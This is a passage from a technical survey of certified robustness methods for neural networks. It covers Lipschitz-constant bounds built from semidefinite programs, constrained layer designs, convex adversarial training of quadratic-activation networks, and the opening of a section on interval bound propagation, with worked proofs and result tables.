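The simplest bound on L is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. It is valid because the Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in turn is at most the product of their constants, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves. But the bound can be loose even on a tiny network. The network |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and 1. Each pair has norm √2, so the bound is 2, but the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. The bound is loose here because it doesn't account for the two neurons never being active at the same time.

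In 2019 Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues published a tighter bound, LipSDP, which uses a property of the activation function. Take any two inputs. If a neuron's pre-activation differs by Δs between them and its activation by Δz, then Δz is Δs times a number between 0 and 1. It follows that

Δz(Δs − Δz) ≥ 0.

This holds for the ReLU and also for tanh, a smooth activation function whose slope never exceeds 1.

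Now take a network with one hidden layer, incoming weights W and outgoing weights V. If the input changes by Δx, the pre-activations change by Δs = WΔx and the scores by VΔz. The aim is to show that ‖VΔz‖² never exceeds L²‖Δx‖². Choose a non-negative multiplier tⱼ for each neuron and require that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖VΔz‖² − 2 Σⱼ tⱼΔzⱼ(Δsⱼ − Δzⱼ) ≥ 0

for all Δx and Δz, including combinations that the network cannot produce. For those that it can produce, the last sum is non-negative, so what remains after dropping it is at least as large, and L is a valid bound.

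The left side is a quadratic expression in Δx and Δz. It is never negative exactly when the following matrix has no negative eigenvalues, where T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers and I is the identity matrix:

| | Δx | Δz |
|---|---|---|
| **Δx** | L²I | −WᵀT |
| **Δz** | −TW | 2T − VᵀV |

For |x|, the choice T = I and L = 1 turns the expression into

Δx² − 2Δx·Δz₁ + 2Δx·Δz₂ + Δz₁² + Δz₂² − 2Δz₁Δz₂ = (Δx − Δz₁ + Δz₂)².

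A square is never negative, so the matrix inequality implies that L is at most 1. This bound is exact, and it is half the product of the norms.

The multiplier matrix T has to be diagonal. LipSDP's most accurate version also allowed multipliers that couple two neurons, which assumes that the difference between two neurons' activations obeys the same slope rule as a single neuron. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) showed in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* that this assumption is false. Suppose one ReLU neuron's pre-activation rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The first pre-activation rises by 0.5 more than the second, but its activation rises by 1 less because a ReLU is flat below zero. They also built a network of two tanh neurons that closely follows a cosine, so its true Lipschitz constant is about 1, but the coupled version gave upper bounds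 arbitrarily close to zero.

The multipliers play the same role as the vector c in the gradient SDP bound. Like that bound, this one does not depend on the biases and holds over the whole input space, so training has to flatten the network everywhere. But a single value of L applies to every pair of classes, whereas the 2018 scheme needed a separate semidefinite program for each pair.

Depth is no longer an obstacle, because each neuron has its own variable. Each additional hidden layer adds a block of rows and columns that connects only to the blocks for adjacent layers.

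### Alternating between the data and the inequality

For a trained network, finding the smallest L is a semidefinite program. During training the weights are also unknown, so the matrix contains the product TW of two unknowns and the problem is no longer convex. Pauli and colleagues fixed T in advance, using the multipliers that LipSDP gives for a network trained without the limit. They also added rows to the matrix for the scores, which removes the square VᵀV. With both changes, the condition is linear in the weights and L².

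They then split the training with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which keeps two copies of the weights. Each round has three steps:

1. Gradient descent adjusts the first copy to fit the data, with a penalty for straying from the second copy.
2. A semidefinite solver finds a second copy that satisfies the matrix inequality, stays close to the first, and has a small L.
3. An update raises the price of the remaining disagreement between the copies.

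In another version, the user chooses L, and the solver treats it as a fixed limit. The second copy satisfies this limit after every round, so training can stop after any round and still produce a network with the guarantee. The 2018 penalty doesn't let the user set the bound directly, only influence it through the penalty's strength. The guarantee applies only to the second copy, and because the loss isn't convex, the two copies may not converge.

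Pauli and colleagues tested the first version on a toy problem with two input coordinates and three classes, using two hidden layers of 10 tanh neurons each. For MNIST, they shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels and used one hidden layer of 50 neurons. They compared this version with ordinary training and with training that penalized the squared weights. On the toy problem, they chose ADMM's settings so that L would be close to its value under the weight penalty.

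| Task | Training | Bound on L | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Ordinary | 242 | 88.7% | 0.07 | 13 s |
| Toy | Weight penalty | 69.5 | 86.1% | 0.27 | 17 s |
| Toy | ADMM | 67.2 | 90.6% | 0.22 | 531 s |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 96.6 | 96.7% | 0.09 | 56 s |
| MNIST | Weight penalty | 9.49 | 90.6% | 0.26 | 57 s |
| MNIST | ADMM | 8.74 | 96.5% | 0.20 | 2,566 s |

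ADMM made the MNIST network eleven times less sensitive with almost no loss of accuracy, but dividing the ordinary network's last layer by 11 would have done the same with no loss at all. The comparison with the weight penalty is better evidence for ADMM, because the ADMM network had a lower cross-entropy loss at nearly the same L, and that loss, unlike accuracy, depends on how far the correct class's score leads the others. The team tested robustness only with random noise and gave no certified accuracy.

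Training a network with 50 hidden neurons on MNIST under this limit took 45 times as long as ordinary training. The solver's computation grows with the cube of the number of variables, which include every weight. Pauli and colleagues therefore recommend using ADMM to refine a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

### A barrier instead of a solver

Two years later, the same Stuttgart group removed the solver. *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (Pauli, Funcke and colleagues, 2022) adds a single term to the loss, −ρ·log det M, where M is the matrix from the inequality and ρ is a small positive number. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so the loss rises without limit as the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero, which keeps gradient descent from violating the inequality. Training can start from a network with small weights, because small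 enough weights satisfy any limit on L.

The 2018 penalty affects the weight updates at every step, even when the bound is already small, whereas the barrier has little effect well inside the limit and a very large one close to it. A step that is too long could still cross the limit, so the method takes short steps and checks each one with a Cholesky decomposition of M. This decomposition expresses M as a triangular matrix times its transpose, and it succeeds only if all the eigenvalues of M are positive. It also yields the inverse of M, which is needed for the gradient anyway, so the check requires no extra computation.

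M is zero except in the blocks that link neighbouring layers, so the decomposition splits into one small decomposition per layer, and the gradient needs only the corresponding blocks of the inverse. Since no step requires solving a convex problem, T no longer has to stay fixed, and gradient descent can adjust the multipliers along with the weights, as the 2018 training loop did with c.

The table gives averages over differently initialised networks. The limit on L was 50 for the toy networks and 20 for the MNIST barrier network, which had hidden layers of 100 and 30 tanh neurons. Times are multiples of the time ordinary training takes in the same software.

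| Task | Training | Bound on L | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Ordinary | 10,780 | 86.8% | 1 |
| Toy | ADMM | 46.1 | 85.1% | 78.7 |
| Toy | Projection after each step | 48.3 | 90.2% | 7.4 |
| Toy | Barrier, trained multipliers | 43.9 | 90.3% | 1.15 |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 597 | 97.8% | 1 |
| MNIST | Barrier, trained multipliers | 16.7 | 98.2% | 1.74 |
| MNIST | ADMM | 7.8 | 88.3% | 104 |

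The gain in speed is clear, but the gain in accuracy on MNIST is harder to judge because the ADMM network had a bound less than half as large and the same method had reached 96.5% in the 2020 paper. Neither paper explains the drop from 96.5%.

The largest networks in the 2022 paper were generative. A Wasserstein GAN trains an image generator against a second network, the discriminator, which scores real images above generated ones. The gap between the scores measures how far apart the two sets of images are, but only if the discriminator's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. One common method clips the weights to a narrow range. On small MNIST images, it produced discriminators with a Lipschitz bound of 0.005, far flatter than necessary. Another penalises steep gradients at sampled points, and it gave a bound of 1,234. Training with the barrier gave a bound of about 1.4, which exceeded 1 only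 because the final check had to use a cruder calculation. Training with the barrier took 2.4 times as long as with clipping, but after 100 epochs only the generator trained with the barrier produced recognisable digits.

### A convex reformulation and a shortcut

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) returns to the product TW. Its method, Lip-Loop, uses the loop transformation, a change of variables from control theory that shifts and rescales each activation function so that its slopes lie between −1 and 1. In the new variables, the matrix inequality is convex in the weights, the multipliers and L² together, so T doesn't have to be chosen in advance. The full training problem is still nonconvex, because the loss depends on the original weights and the equation linking the old and new variables isn't convex.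 Lip-Loop therefore has to alternate between them with ADMM, with no guarantee of convergence. Its solver's running time also grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

For larger networks, the paper proposes RS-LMI, which replaces the single large inequality with a small one for each layer, requiring that τI − WᵀW have no negative eigenvalues, where W is that layer's weight matrix. The smallest τ that satisfies this is the squared spectral norm of W. The bound on L is the product of the square roots of the layers' τ values, so RS-LMI goes back to multiplying spectral norms. A theorem in the paper states that the large inequality splits into these small ones with no loss. The network for |x| is a counterexample, since the layer-by-layer bound on L is 2 and the bound from the large inequality is 1.

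RS-LMI saves further time by checking each layer's inequality only on a few random combinations of directions. A direction outside these can stretch the input more than τ allows, so the limit holds only with high probability. Proving it would require computing the spectral norms properly after training, which is easy.

| Task and network | Method | Accuracy | Bound on L | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
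| MNIST, fully connected | ADMM | 96.3% | 13.2 | – | – |
| MNIST, fully connected | Barrier | 97.2% | 16.9 | – | – |
| MNIST, fully connected | Lip-Loop | 97.1% | 9.8 | – | – |
| MNIST, fully connected | RS-LMI | 97.8% | 10.3 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | LipDiff | 80% | 14.8 | 2,777 s | 60 GB |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | RS-LMI | 83.1% | 13.6 | 1,102 s | 0.24 GB |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | LipDiff | 66% | 52,546 | 29,648 s | 117 GB |
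| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | RS-LMI | 63% | 65,464 | 1,533 s | 5.4 GB |

LipDiff (2024) keeps the full semidefinite bound but rewrites it as an eigenvalue problem that ordinary training software can handle. RS-LMI's bounds are close to those of the full semidefinite methods even though its formula is looser. Training helps explain this, because it pushed each network towards weights for which the formula used to train it gives a small value.

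The ImageNet figures are useless as certificates. With L at 65,464 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the top class would need a lead of about 360 to certify a change of one brightness level in a single pixel. The CIFAR-10 bound is more reasonable, since a lead of 2.7 would certify a radius of 36/255, a common choice in tests. But ul Abdeen and colleagues don't report how many images have such a lead.

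### Layers that cannot break the inequality

Another approach is to build each layer from a formula that satisfies the inequality for any parameter values. The network can then be trained by ordinary gradient descent, without a solver, barrier or check. Alexandre Araujo and colleagues published one family of such layers in 2023, and Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester published another the same year.

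The main layer in the Araujo family, SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz layer), computes

h(x) = x − 2WᵀD⁻¹·ReLU(Wx + b).

Row i of W holds the incoming weights wᵢ of neuron i. D is a diagonal matrix with entries Dᵢ = Σⱼ|wᵢ·wⱼ|, the sum of the absolute dot products of wᵢ with the weights of every neuron in the layer, including neuron i. The claim is that h has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for every W that has no all-zero row.

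For two inputs that differ by Δx, the outputs differ by Δh = Δx − 2WᵀD⁻¹Δz. Multiplying out, with Δs = WΔx,

‖Δh‖² = ‖Δx‖² − 4 Σᵢ ΔsᵢΔzᵢ/Dᵢ + 4‖WᵀD⁻¹Δz‖².

The slope rule says that ΔsᵢΔzᵢ is at least Δzᵢ², so the middle term subtracts at least 4 Σᵢ Δzᵢ²/Dᵢ.

For the last term, write uᵢ = Δzᵢ/Dᵢ. Then

‖Wᵀu‖² = Σᵢⱼ uᵢuⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ) ≤ Σᵢⱼ |wᵢ·wⱼ|·(uᵢ² + uⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ Dᵢuᵢ² = Σᵢ Δzᵢ²/Dᵢ,

because the product of two numbers is never larger in size than the average of their squares. The last term therefore adds at most 4 Σᵢ Δzᵢ²/Dᵢ, which is no more than the middle term takes away. So ‖Δh‖ is at most ‖Δx‖.

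The formula corresponds to setting T = 2D⁻¹ in the matrix inequality. It computes valid multipliers directly from the weights, whereas earlier methods had to search for them. With a single input and a single neuron of weight 1, the layer is x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, whose Lipschitz constant is exactly the limit of 1.

The proof uses only the fact that D − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so any diagonal matrix D with this property gives a valid layer. The convex potential layer (CPL), which Laurent Meunier and colleagues published in 2022, sets every diagonal entry of D to the squared spectral norm of W. The almost-orthogonal layer, which is linear, divides each neuron's weights by the square root of the same sum that SLL uses. Araujo and colleagues showed that all of these layers are solutions of the same semidefinite condition.

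Wang and Manchester's sandwich layer has no direct path from input to output. In a simple form it computes 2Aᵀ·ReLU(Bx + b), where A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. (Brau and colleagues list it without the factor 2, but the inequality allows it.) The condition on A and B gives

‖2AᵀΔz‖² = 4‖Δz‖² − 4‖BᵀΔz‖².

The slope rule gives ‖Δz‖² ≤ (BᵀΔz)·Δx, so the right side is at most ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δx − 2BᵀΔz‖², which is at most ‖Δx‖². The layer produces |x| when both entries of A are 1/√2 and the entries of B are 1/√2 and −1/√2. Limiting the product of the norms to 1 instead would have ruled out the factor 2, and the layer could have produced only |x|/2.

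The layer computes A and B with the Cayley transform so that they satisfy their condition. Subtracting any square matrix from its transpose gives a matrix S with Sᵀ = −S, and (I + ½S)(I − ½S)⁻¹ is orthogonal, meaning it preserves all lengths. An extended version handles rectangular matrices. Luo and colleagues note that the basic transform cannot produce orthogonal matrices that map some nonzero vector to its negative.

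According to Brau and colleagues, a stack of plain ReLU layers with limited norms cannot represent the absolute value function without flattening it somewhere. Residual layers such as SLL and CPL, which add their input to their output, don't have this problem. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks with L = 1 can approximate any single-output function with L = 1 on a bounded region. It is not known whether this also holds for functions with several outputs, as in a classifier.

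### Blocks with several inner layers

An SLL layer has one set of ReLUs between its input and the final addition, while a block in a standard residual network contains several layers. The matrix for such a block has an extra entry that links the input directly with the last inner layer, which makes its eigenvalues much harder to control with a formula.

Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, tried Gershgorin's theorem. Under this theorem, every eigenvalue differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. Every eigenvalue therefore has the right sign if each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row. The bound on ‖Wᵀu‖² for the SLL layer uses the same idea, and works well because it is applied once, to a single matrix. In a deep block, the estimates compound from layer to layer. The multipliers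 for the first layer grew very large and forced its weights towards zero, leaving only the direct path. When tested on ½·sin(x), whose slope never exceeds ½, the network learned a straight line with every optimiser, activation function, width and depth tried.

Later that year Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, replaced the estimate with an exact factorisation. They write the matrix as LDLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix with ones on its diagonal and D has one block per layer. The whole matrix has no negative eigenvalues exactly when none of the blocks has any. This condition on each block limits one weight matrix, given the weights of the layers before it. To keep a matrix's norm below γ, the method computes the matrix as γW(αI + WᵀW)^(−½), where W is an unconstrained matrix and α is a positive number. This changes each singular value σ of W, the factor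 by which W stretches one of its principal directions, into γσ/√(α + σ²), which is always less than γ.

The construction fixes all the multipliers at 1. This loses no generality for ReLU networks, because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the function, so this rescaling can absorb the multiplier.

### Certified accuracy, and where these networks stand

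Juston and Sreenivas's team compared six kinds of layer on 121 small classification tasks from the UCI repository, a collection of mostly tabular data from fields such as physics and biology. Every network had four hidden layers of 32 to 512 neurons. The table shows average certified accuracy at the given Euclidean radius.

| Layer | Clean accuracy | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
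| Sandwich | 72.2% | 55.9% | 48.4% |
| LDLᵀ, residual | 70.2% | 52.9% | 44.9% |
| LDLᵀ, plain | 72.2% | 42.9% | 35.4% |

SLL layers certified 49.8% at 72/255. At a radius of 1, the residual LDLᵀ network certified 21.7%, a network with orthogonal weights 19.7%, and almost-orthogonal layers 10.0%. The tasks vary so widely that the averages have standard deviations of around 25 points, but paired tests across the tasks support the ranking. Sandwich layers beat every other kind at each radius, and only they beat the residual LDLᵀ network. The radii come from research on images, where 72/255 is a change of 72 brightness levels in one pixel. On tabular data, their meaning depends on how each column is scaled.

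The plain LDLᵀ network and the sandwich network were equally accurate on clean data, but their certified accuracies differed by 13 points. A limit on L fixes only the denominator of the certified radius. The lead in the numerator depends on the loss function, and Juston and colleagues trained all six kinds of network with ordinary cross-entropy, which does little to increase the lead once the right class has a high probability. Brau and colleagues describe losses designed to increase it. One is zero only when the lead exceeds √2·L·ε, the condition for a certificate at radius ε. Another subtracts a fixed amount from the right class's score during training, so the network needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. The table may therefore understate the certified accuracy that each kind of layer can reach.

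In their account of the field in 2026, Brau and colleagues do not rank the constructions, because the best choice depends on memory, computing time and the target radius. They list about a dozen, including the three semidefinite layers. Most of the others make each weight matrix orthogonal or nearly so, which requires no semidefinite argument. One of these is LipNeXt, a 2026 design for networks with billions of parameters, whose optimiser moves only among orthogonal matrices. Extra training data helps all of these networks. Images from generative models have added up to 8 percentage points of certified accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 each doubling of the training set adds about 5.

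Attention layers in transformers multiply the input by functions of itself, so no finite L holds for all inputs. Researchers have designed substitutes with a finite constant, but nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Errors in the computed constant are a more immediate danger, since an L that is too small makes every certified radius too large. The power method, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of GloRo, a method that multiplies spectral norms. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. CPL layers also depend on a spectral norm, and underestimating it invalidates the proof that L is at most 1. SLL layers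 avoid this risk because D is a sum of absolute values, though rounding errors can still affect them.

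## Adversarial training of polynomial networks as a semidefinite program

Limiting the Lipschitz constant doesn't make training convex, so gradient descent can still settle on a poor network. In *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) replaced the ReLU with a quadratic activation, which let them write training as a single semidefinite program. Its solution is the best network of this kind, and the program accounts exactly for the worst case around each training example.

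### A network that is a quadratic function

The network has one hidden layer and separates two classes, so it needs only one score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other. Each neuron applies σ(s) = as² + bs + c, with a = 0.09, b = 0.5 and c = 0.47, which is a least-squares fit to the ReLU. If neuron j has incoming weights uⱼ and outgoing weight αⱼ, then

f(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ(a(uⱼ·x)² + b(uⱼ·x) + c) = a·xᵀQx + b·gᵀx + c·h,

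where Q = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ, g = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ and h = Σⱼ αⱼ. The score is a quadratic function of the input, however many neurons there are. No neuron switches on or off, whereas the gradient SDP bound for ReLU networks had to allow for every combination of switches.

The score is also linear in Q, g and h, though not in the weights. Bartan and Pilanci (2021) had used this linearity in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts* to make ordinary training convex. Each neuron with a positive αⱼ contributes αⱼ(uⱼ, 1)(uⱼ, 1)ᵀ to a matrix Z, so Z has no negative eigenvalues. They also require every uⱼ to have length 1, which makes the last diagonal entry of Z equal to the sum of the others.

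Every matrix with these two properties comes from a set of neurons. An eigendecomposition writes Z as a sum of terms ppᵀ. In some of the vectors p, the part that should become uⱼ is too long compared with the last entry, and in others it is too short. Rotating one vector of each kind together leaves the sum of their two terms unchanged, and at some angle one of the pair has the right proportions. Repeating this step yields all the neurons. Bartan and Pilanci call this procedure neural decomposition. Neurons with negative outgoing weights go into a second matrix Z′, and Z − Z′ describes the whole network. With d input coordinates, the best network needs at most 2(d + 1) neurons.

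The last diagonal entries of Z and Z′ add up to Σⱼ|αⱼ|, so a penalty on that sum keeps the problem convex. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises squared weights, makes it non-convex. If the activation is s², the scale of a neuron's output depends only on w = |α|·‖u‖², and the smallest squared penalty for a given w grows like w^(2/3). One large neuron therefore has a smaller penalty than two small ones with the same total w. Bartan and Pilanci prove that training under this penalty is NP-hard. Penalising cubes instead of squares makes the smallest penalty proportional to w, and the problem becomes convex again.

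### The worst case as a matrix inequality

Let y be the label, +1 or −1, so that y·f(x) is positive when the network classifies x correctly. Kuelbs and colleagues want this signed score to stay above some δ for every change Δ to the input with Euclidean length at most r. Finding the lowest score means minimizing a quadratic function, which need not be convex, under one quadratic constraint, ‖Δ‖² ≤ r².

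The S-procedure, a theorem much used in control theory, settles such problems exactly. The signed score is at least δ throughout the ball if and only if some λ ≥ 0 satisfies

y·f(x + Δ) − δ − λ(r² − ‖Δ‖²) ≥ 0

for every Δ, inside the ball or outside. One direction is easy, because the subtracted product is non-negative inside the ball. The other direction says that a suitable λ exists whenever the claim is true, and it holds here because there is only one condition on Δ. The activation SDP bound has several conditions for every ReLU, which is why it can be loose.

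As with the Lipschitz bound, this condition holds exactly when a matrix has no negative eigenvalues:

| | Δ | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Δ** | λI + y·aQ | y(aQx + ½bg) |
| **1** | the same entries, transposed | y·f(x) − λr² − δ |

Kuelbs and colleagues print the inequality with the signs of the f and δ terms reversed. This looks like a mistake, because a solver using the printed version could make δ arbitrarily large for any network.

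As an example, take two neurons with activation s², incoming weights along the two diagonals of the plane, and outgoing weights 1 and −1. The score is f(x) = 2x₁x₂, which is shaped like a saddle. At the input (1, 1), with label +1, the choice λ = 1 gives

2(1 + Δ₁)(1 + Δ₂) = (1 − r²) + (r² − Δ₁² − Δ₂²) + (1 + Δ₁ + Δ₂)².

Inside the ball, the last two terms are never negative, so the score is at least 1 − r². For r = 0.8, this bound is 0.36, and an attacker can lower the score to exactly that value.

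### One convex problem with the same optimum

Each training example has its own δᵢ, its own λᵢ and its own matrix inequality. The program minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − δᵢ) + β(sum of the last diagonal entries of Z and Z′)

over all of these together with Z and Z′. Each λᵢ multiplies only fixed numbers, not unknown weights as in Lipschitz training, so the inequalities are linear in the unknowns.

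Any network gives matrices Z and Z′ with the same loss and penalty, and neural decomposition turns any such matrices back into a network. The convex program and the original non-convex problem therefore have the same minimum. This equivalence requires input perturbations in a Euclidean ball, incoming weights of length 1, a penalty on Σⱼ|αⱼ|, a convex loss that never rises as the worst-case signed score improves, and at least rank(Z) + rank(Z′) neurons. A solver needs no learning rate or starting point, but the user still has to choose r and β.

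The choice of norm matters most. The S-procedure is no longer exact for the ℓ∞ ball, because this ball is a cube with a separate condition for each coordinate. In *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) studied classifiers that use the sign of a degree-two polynomial, with perturbations in a cube. They proved that finding such a classifier with a small error rate on perturbed inputs is computationally hard, even when one exists that makes no errors at the same radius. Their efficient algorithm guarantees low error only at a radius smaller by a factor that grows like √(log d).

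### The exact distance to the decision boundary

A second semidefinite program computes the distance from a correctly classified input x to the decision boundary, where the network's score f is zero. It finds the largest s such that every point with y·f ≤ 0 is at a squared distance of at least s from x. Including points beyond the boundary doesn't change the answer, because the straight line from x to any of them crosses the boundary first. The S-procedure again replaces the condition with one matrix inequality, provided that f takes both positive and negative values. The weights are already known, so the only unknowns are s and λ.

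In the example, rearranging the identity gives

Δ₁² + Δ₂² = 1 + (1 + Δ₁ + Δ₂)² − f(x + Δ).

Wherever the score is zero or negative, the right side is at least 1, so every boundary point is at a distance of at least 1. The boundary point (0, 1) is at a distance of exactly 1.

This is stronger than the certificates for ReLU networks, which leave a range of radii where neither the attack nor the proof succeeds. It also applies to any degree-two network with one hidden layer, however it was trained. For more than two classes, Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* that it is enough to find the distance at which each other class ties with the predicted one and take the smallest. Ties where a third class scores higher don't have to be excluded.

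### The breast cancer experiment

Kuelbs and colleagues solved the program on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which records nine features of each tissue sample and whether the tumour was malignant. They trained one network with r = 1.5 and another with the convex program for ordinary training, then attacked both with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attack size is the largest change to any feature.

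| Training | No attack | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 94.3% | 86.4% | 75.0% | 62.9% | 56.4% |
| Adversarial | 100% | 94.3% | 92.1% | 91.4% | 89.3% | 85.0% |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy against the larger attacks and did not reduce clean accuracy. But these figures measure resistance to only one weak attack. With nine features, the largest cube that fits in a Euclidean ball of radius 1.5 has radius 0.5, so the attacks in the table are at least eight times larger than anything the training condition covers.

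The exact distances suggest that the accuracies are far too high as estimates of worst-case accuracy. For the ordinary network, correctly classified examples were on average 1.94 from the boundary, so fewer than half of them can be 4 or more away. The rest can be misclassified by changing each feature by at most 4. If both measurements use the same scale and similar examples, a perfect attack of size 4 would therefore leave an accuracy below 50%, but FGSM left 94.3%.

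The saddle example shows how FGSM can miss so much. At (1, 1) the gradient is (2, 2), so FGSM subtracts ε from both coordinates. The score becomes 2(1 − ε)², which is never negative, so the attack fails at every size. Lowering only the first coordinate by 4 gives a score of −6.

The benefit of adversarial training is less clear when measured by distance. Among the radii that Kuelbs and colleagues tried, r = 1 gave the smallest average distance, 2.06, only slightly above the ordinary network's 1.94. They reported only averages, although they could have computed each test example's distance and reported the share certified at a given Euclidean radius, which would have been an exact robust accuracy.

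### Retraining the last layers of an image classifier

For images, Kuelbs and colleagues returned to ReLUs and used a different convex program, which is not semidefinite and builds on work by Yatong Bai and colleagues. The program uses a list of activation patterns fixed in advance, each specifying whether a neuron is on or off for every training example. It requires each neuron to keep its pattern throughout the ball around every training example. This makes the network linear inside each ball, so the worst case has a simple formula in any ℓₚ norm.

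The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the rank of the training data, so the team sampled 500. They also replaced the constraints with penalties so that standard machine-learning software could solve the problem on graphics cards, and reported negligible violations. These shortcuts make the method practical, but the solution is no longer guaranteed to be a global optimum.

The team took an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) trained on CIFAR-10 and retrained only two fully connected layers at its end. They compared this with ordinary training and with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. The table gives accuracy under ℓ∞ FGSM attacks on the pixels.

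| Training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7% | 61.3% | 40.4% | 25.2% | 17.3% |
| Sharpness-aware | 92.8% | 73.2% | 52.1% | 27.6% | 13.1% |
| Last layers retrained | 92.9% | 81.6% | 67.1% | 49.9% | 36.0% |

Retraining two layers doubled the accuracy at 4/255 with little computation, which is a good result. None of these figures is a certificate for the whole network, though, because the training covered an ℓ₁ ball of radius 40 around the features that reach the last layers, and nothing guarantees that a small change to the pixels keeps the features inside that ball. A proof would need a Lipschitz bound for all the earlier layers, and such bounds tend to be very large for an ordinary residual network.

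The evidence for resistance to attack is also weak, since PGD attacks might succeed much more often than FGSM attacks. The comparison leaves out PGD adversarial training. By 2018 the best network trained that way was about 47% accurate under attack at 8/255, well above the 36% here.

### What exactness costs

The degree-two activation itself may not reduce accuracy much. Bartan and Pilanci cite deep networks with this activation that reached 95% on CIFAR-10, against 96% with ReLUs, and 76% on CIFAR-100, against 81%. The limit to one hidden layer matters much more. A shallow degree-two network can only compute a quadratic function of its input, and neurons beyond the first 2(d + 1) add nothing. The semidefinite program finds the best robust quadratic classifier, which may be enough for classifying nine tissue measurements but is a poor model of photographs.

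The program also grows quickly with the number of input features. For nine features, each matrix has 10 rows. For MNIST, Z and Z′ would have 785 rows each and together more than 600,000 distinct entries, and each of the 60,000 training images would add another matrix inequality of the same size. Kuelbs and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method impractical for high-dimensional inputs. Computing the distance for an already trained network is much easier because it involves only one such inequality and two unknowns.

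Higher degrees and more layers remove the exactness. Alexandr and colleagues measure how hard it is to find the exact distance to the boundary by counting the critical points of the distance on the boundary, including complex ones. A typical degree-two network with one hidden layer has 2m of them, where m is the number of inputs or hidden neurons, whichever is smaller. With cubic neurons the count is 3(2ᵐ − 1), or about 3 million for m = 20. A second layer of squaring neurons makes the score a degree-four polynomial, and the count is about 7 billion with 20 inputs and at least 20 neurons in each layer. Their method finds every critical point and keeps the nearest real one, so it is exact but feasible only for very small networks. *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a hierarchy of semidefinite programs, instead of a single one, to train with higher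 degrees.

For ReLU networks, convex training offers a weaker guarantee. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, start from a trained network with one hidden layer and penalise the semidefinite bound on its Lipschitz constant. They fix its outgoing weights, its activation patterns on the data and the multipliers in the matrix inequality, which makes the remaining problem convex. The solution is the best network with those choices and is never worse than the starting network on the training objective, but a different starting network could lead to a better one. On some regression tasks, the result was more accurate and more robust to PGD.

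## Training on interval bounds and their successors

Semidefinite training has mostly been used on small networks. For larger networks and the ℓ∞ ball, most progress since 2018 has come from training on interval bounds, which are looser than linear and semidefinite bounds. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, layer by layer. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct class score highest even in the worst case these bounds allow.

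### Passing a box through the network

The perturbation ball is a box, so each input coordinate has a centre μ, its clean value, and a radius r, which is ε. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, compute the box after a layer with weights W and biases b as

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre moves as an ordinary input would. The radius needs absolute values because the worst case for a neuron shifts each of its inputs in whichever direction raises the neuron's value, so nothing cancels.

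ReLU is non-decreasing, so on an input interval with centre μ and radius r, its lowest and highest outputs are ReLU(μ − r) and ReLU(μ + r). The new centre is half their sum, and the new radius is half their difference. The same step works for tanh and sigmoid because they are also non-decreasing.

In the earlier example, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Both inputs have centre 0 and radius ε, so both pre-activations have centre 0 and radius 2ε. The ReLUs map this interval to [0, 2ε], which has centre ε and radius ε. The sum z₁ + z₂ then has centre 2ε and radius 2ε, which gives the same bound of 4ε as before.

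Bounding each score separately would make the bound even looser. Suppose the right class's score is z and a wrong class's score is z − 1, where z lies between 0 and 2. The margin, the wrong score minus the right one, is always −1, but separate bounds on the two scores allow it to reach 1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the right class's final weights from the wrong class's before they apply the last layer, which makes z cancel.

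The training loss has two parts:

κ·loss(ordinary scores, y) + (1 − κ)·loss(worst-case scores, y).

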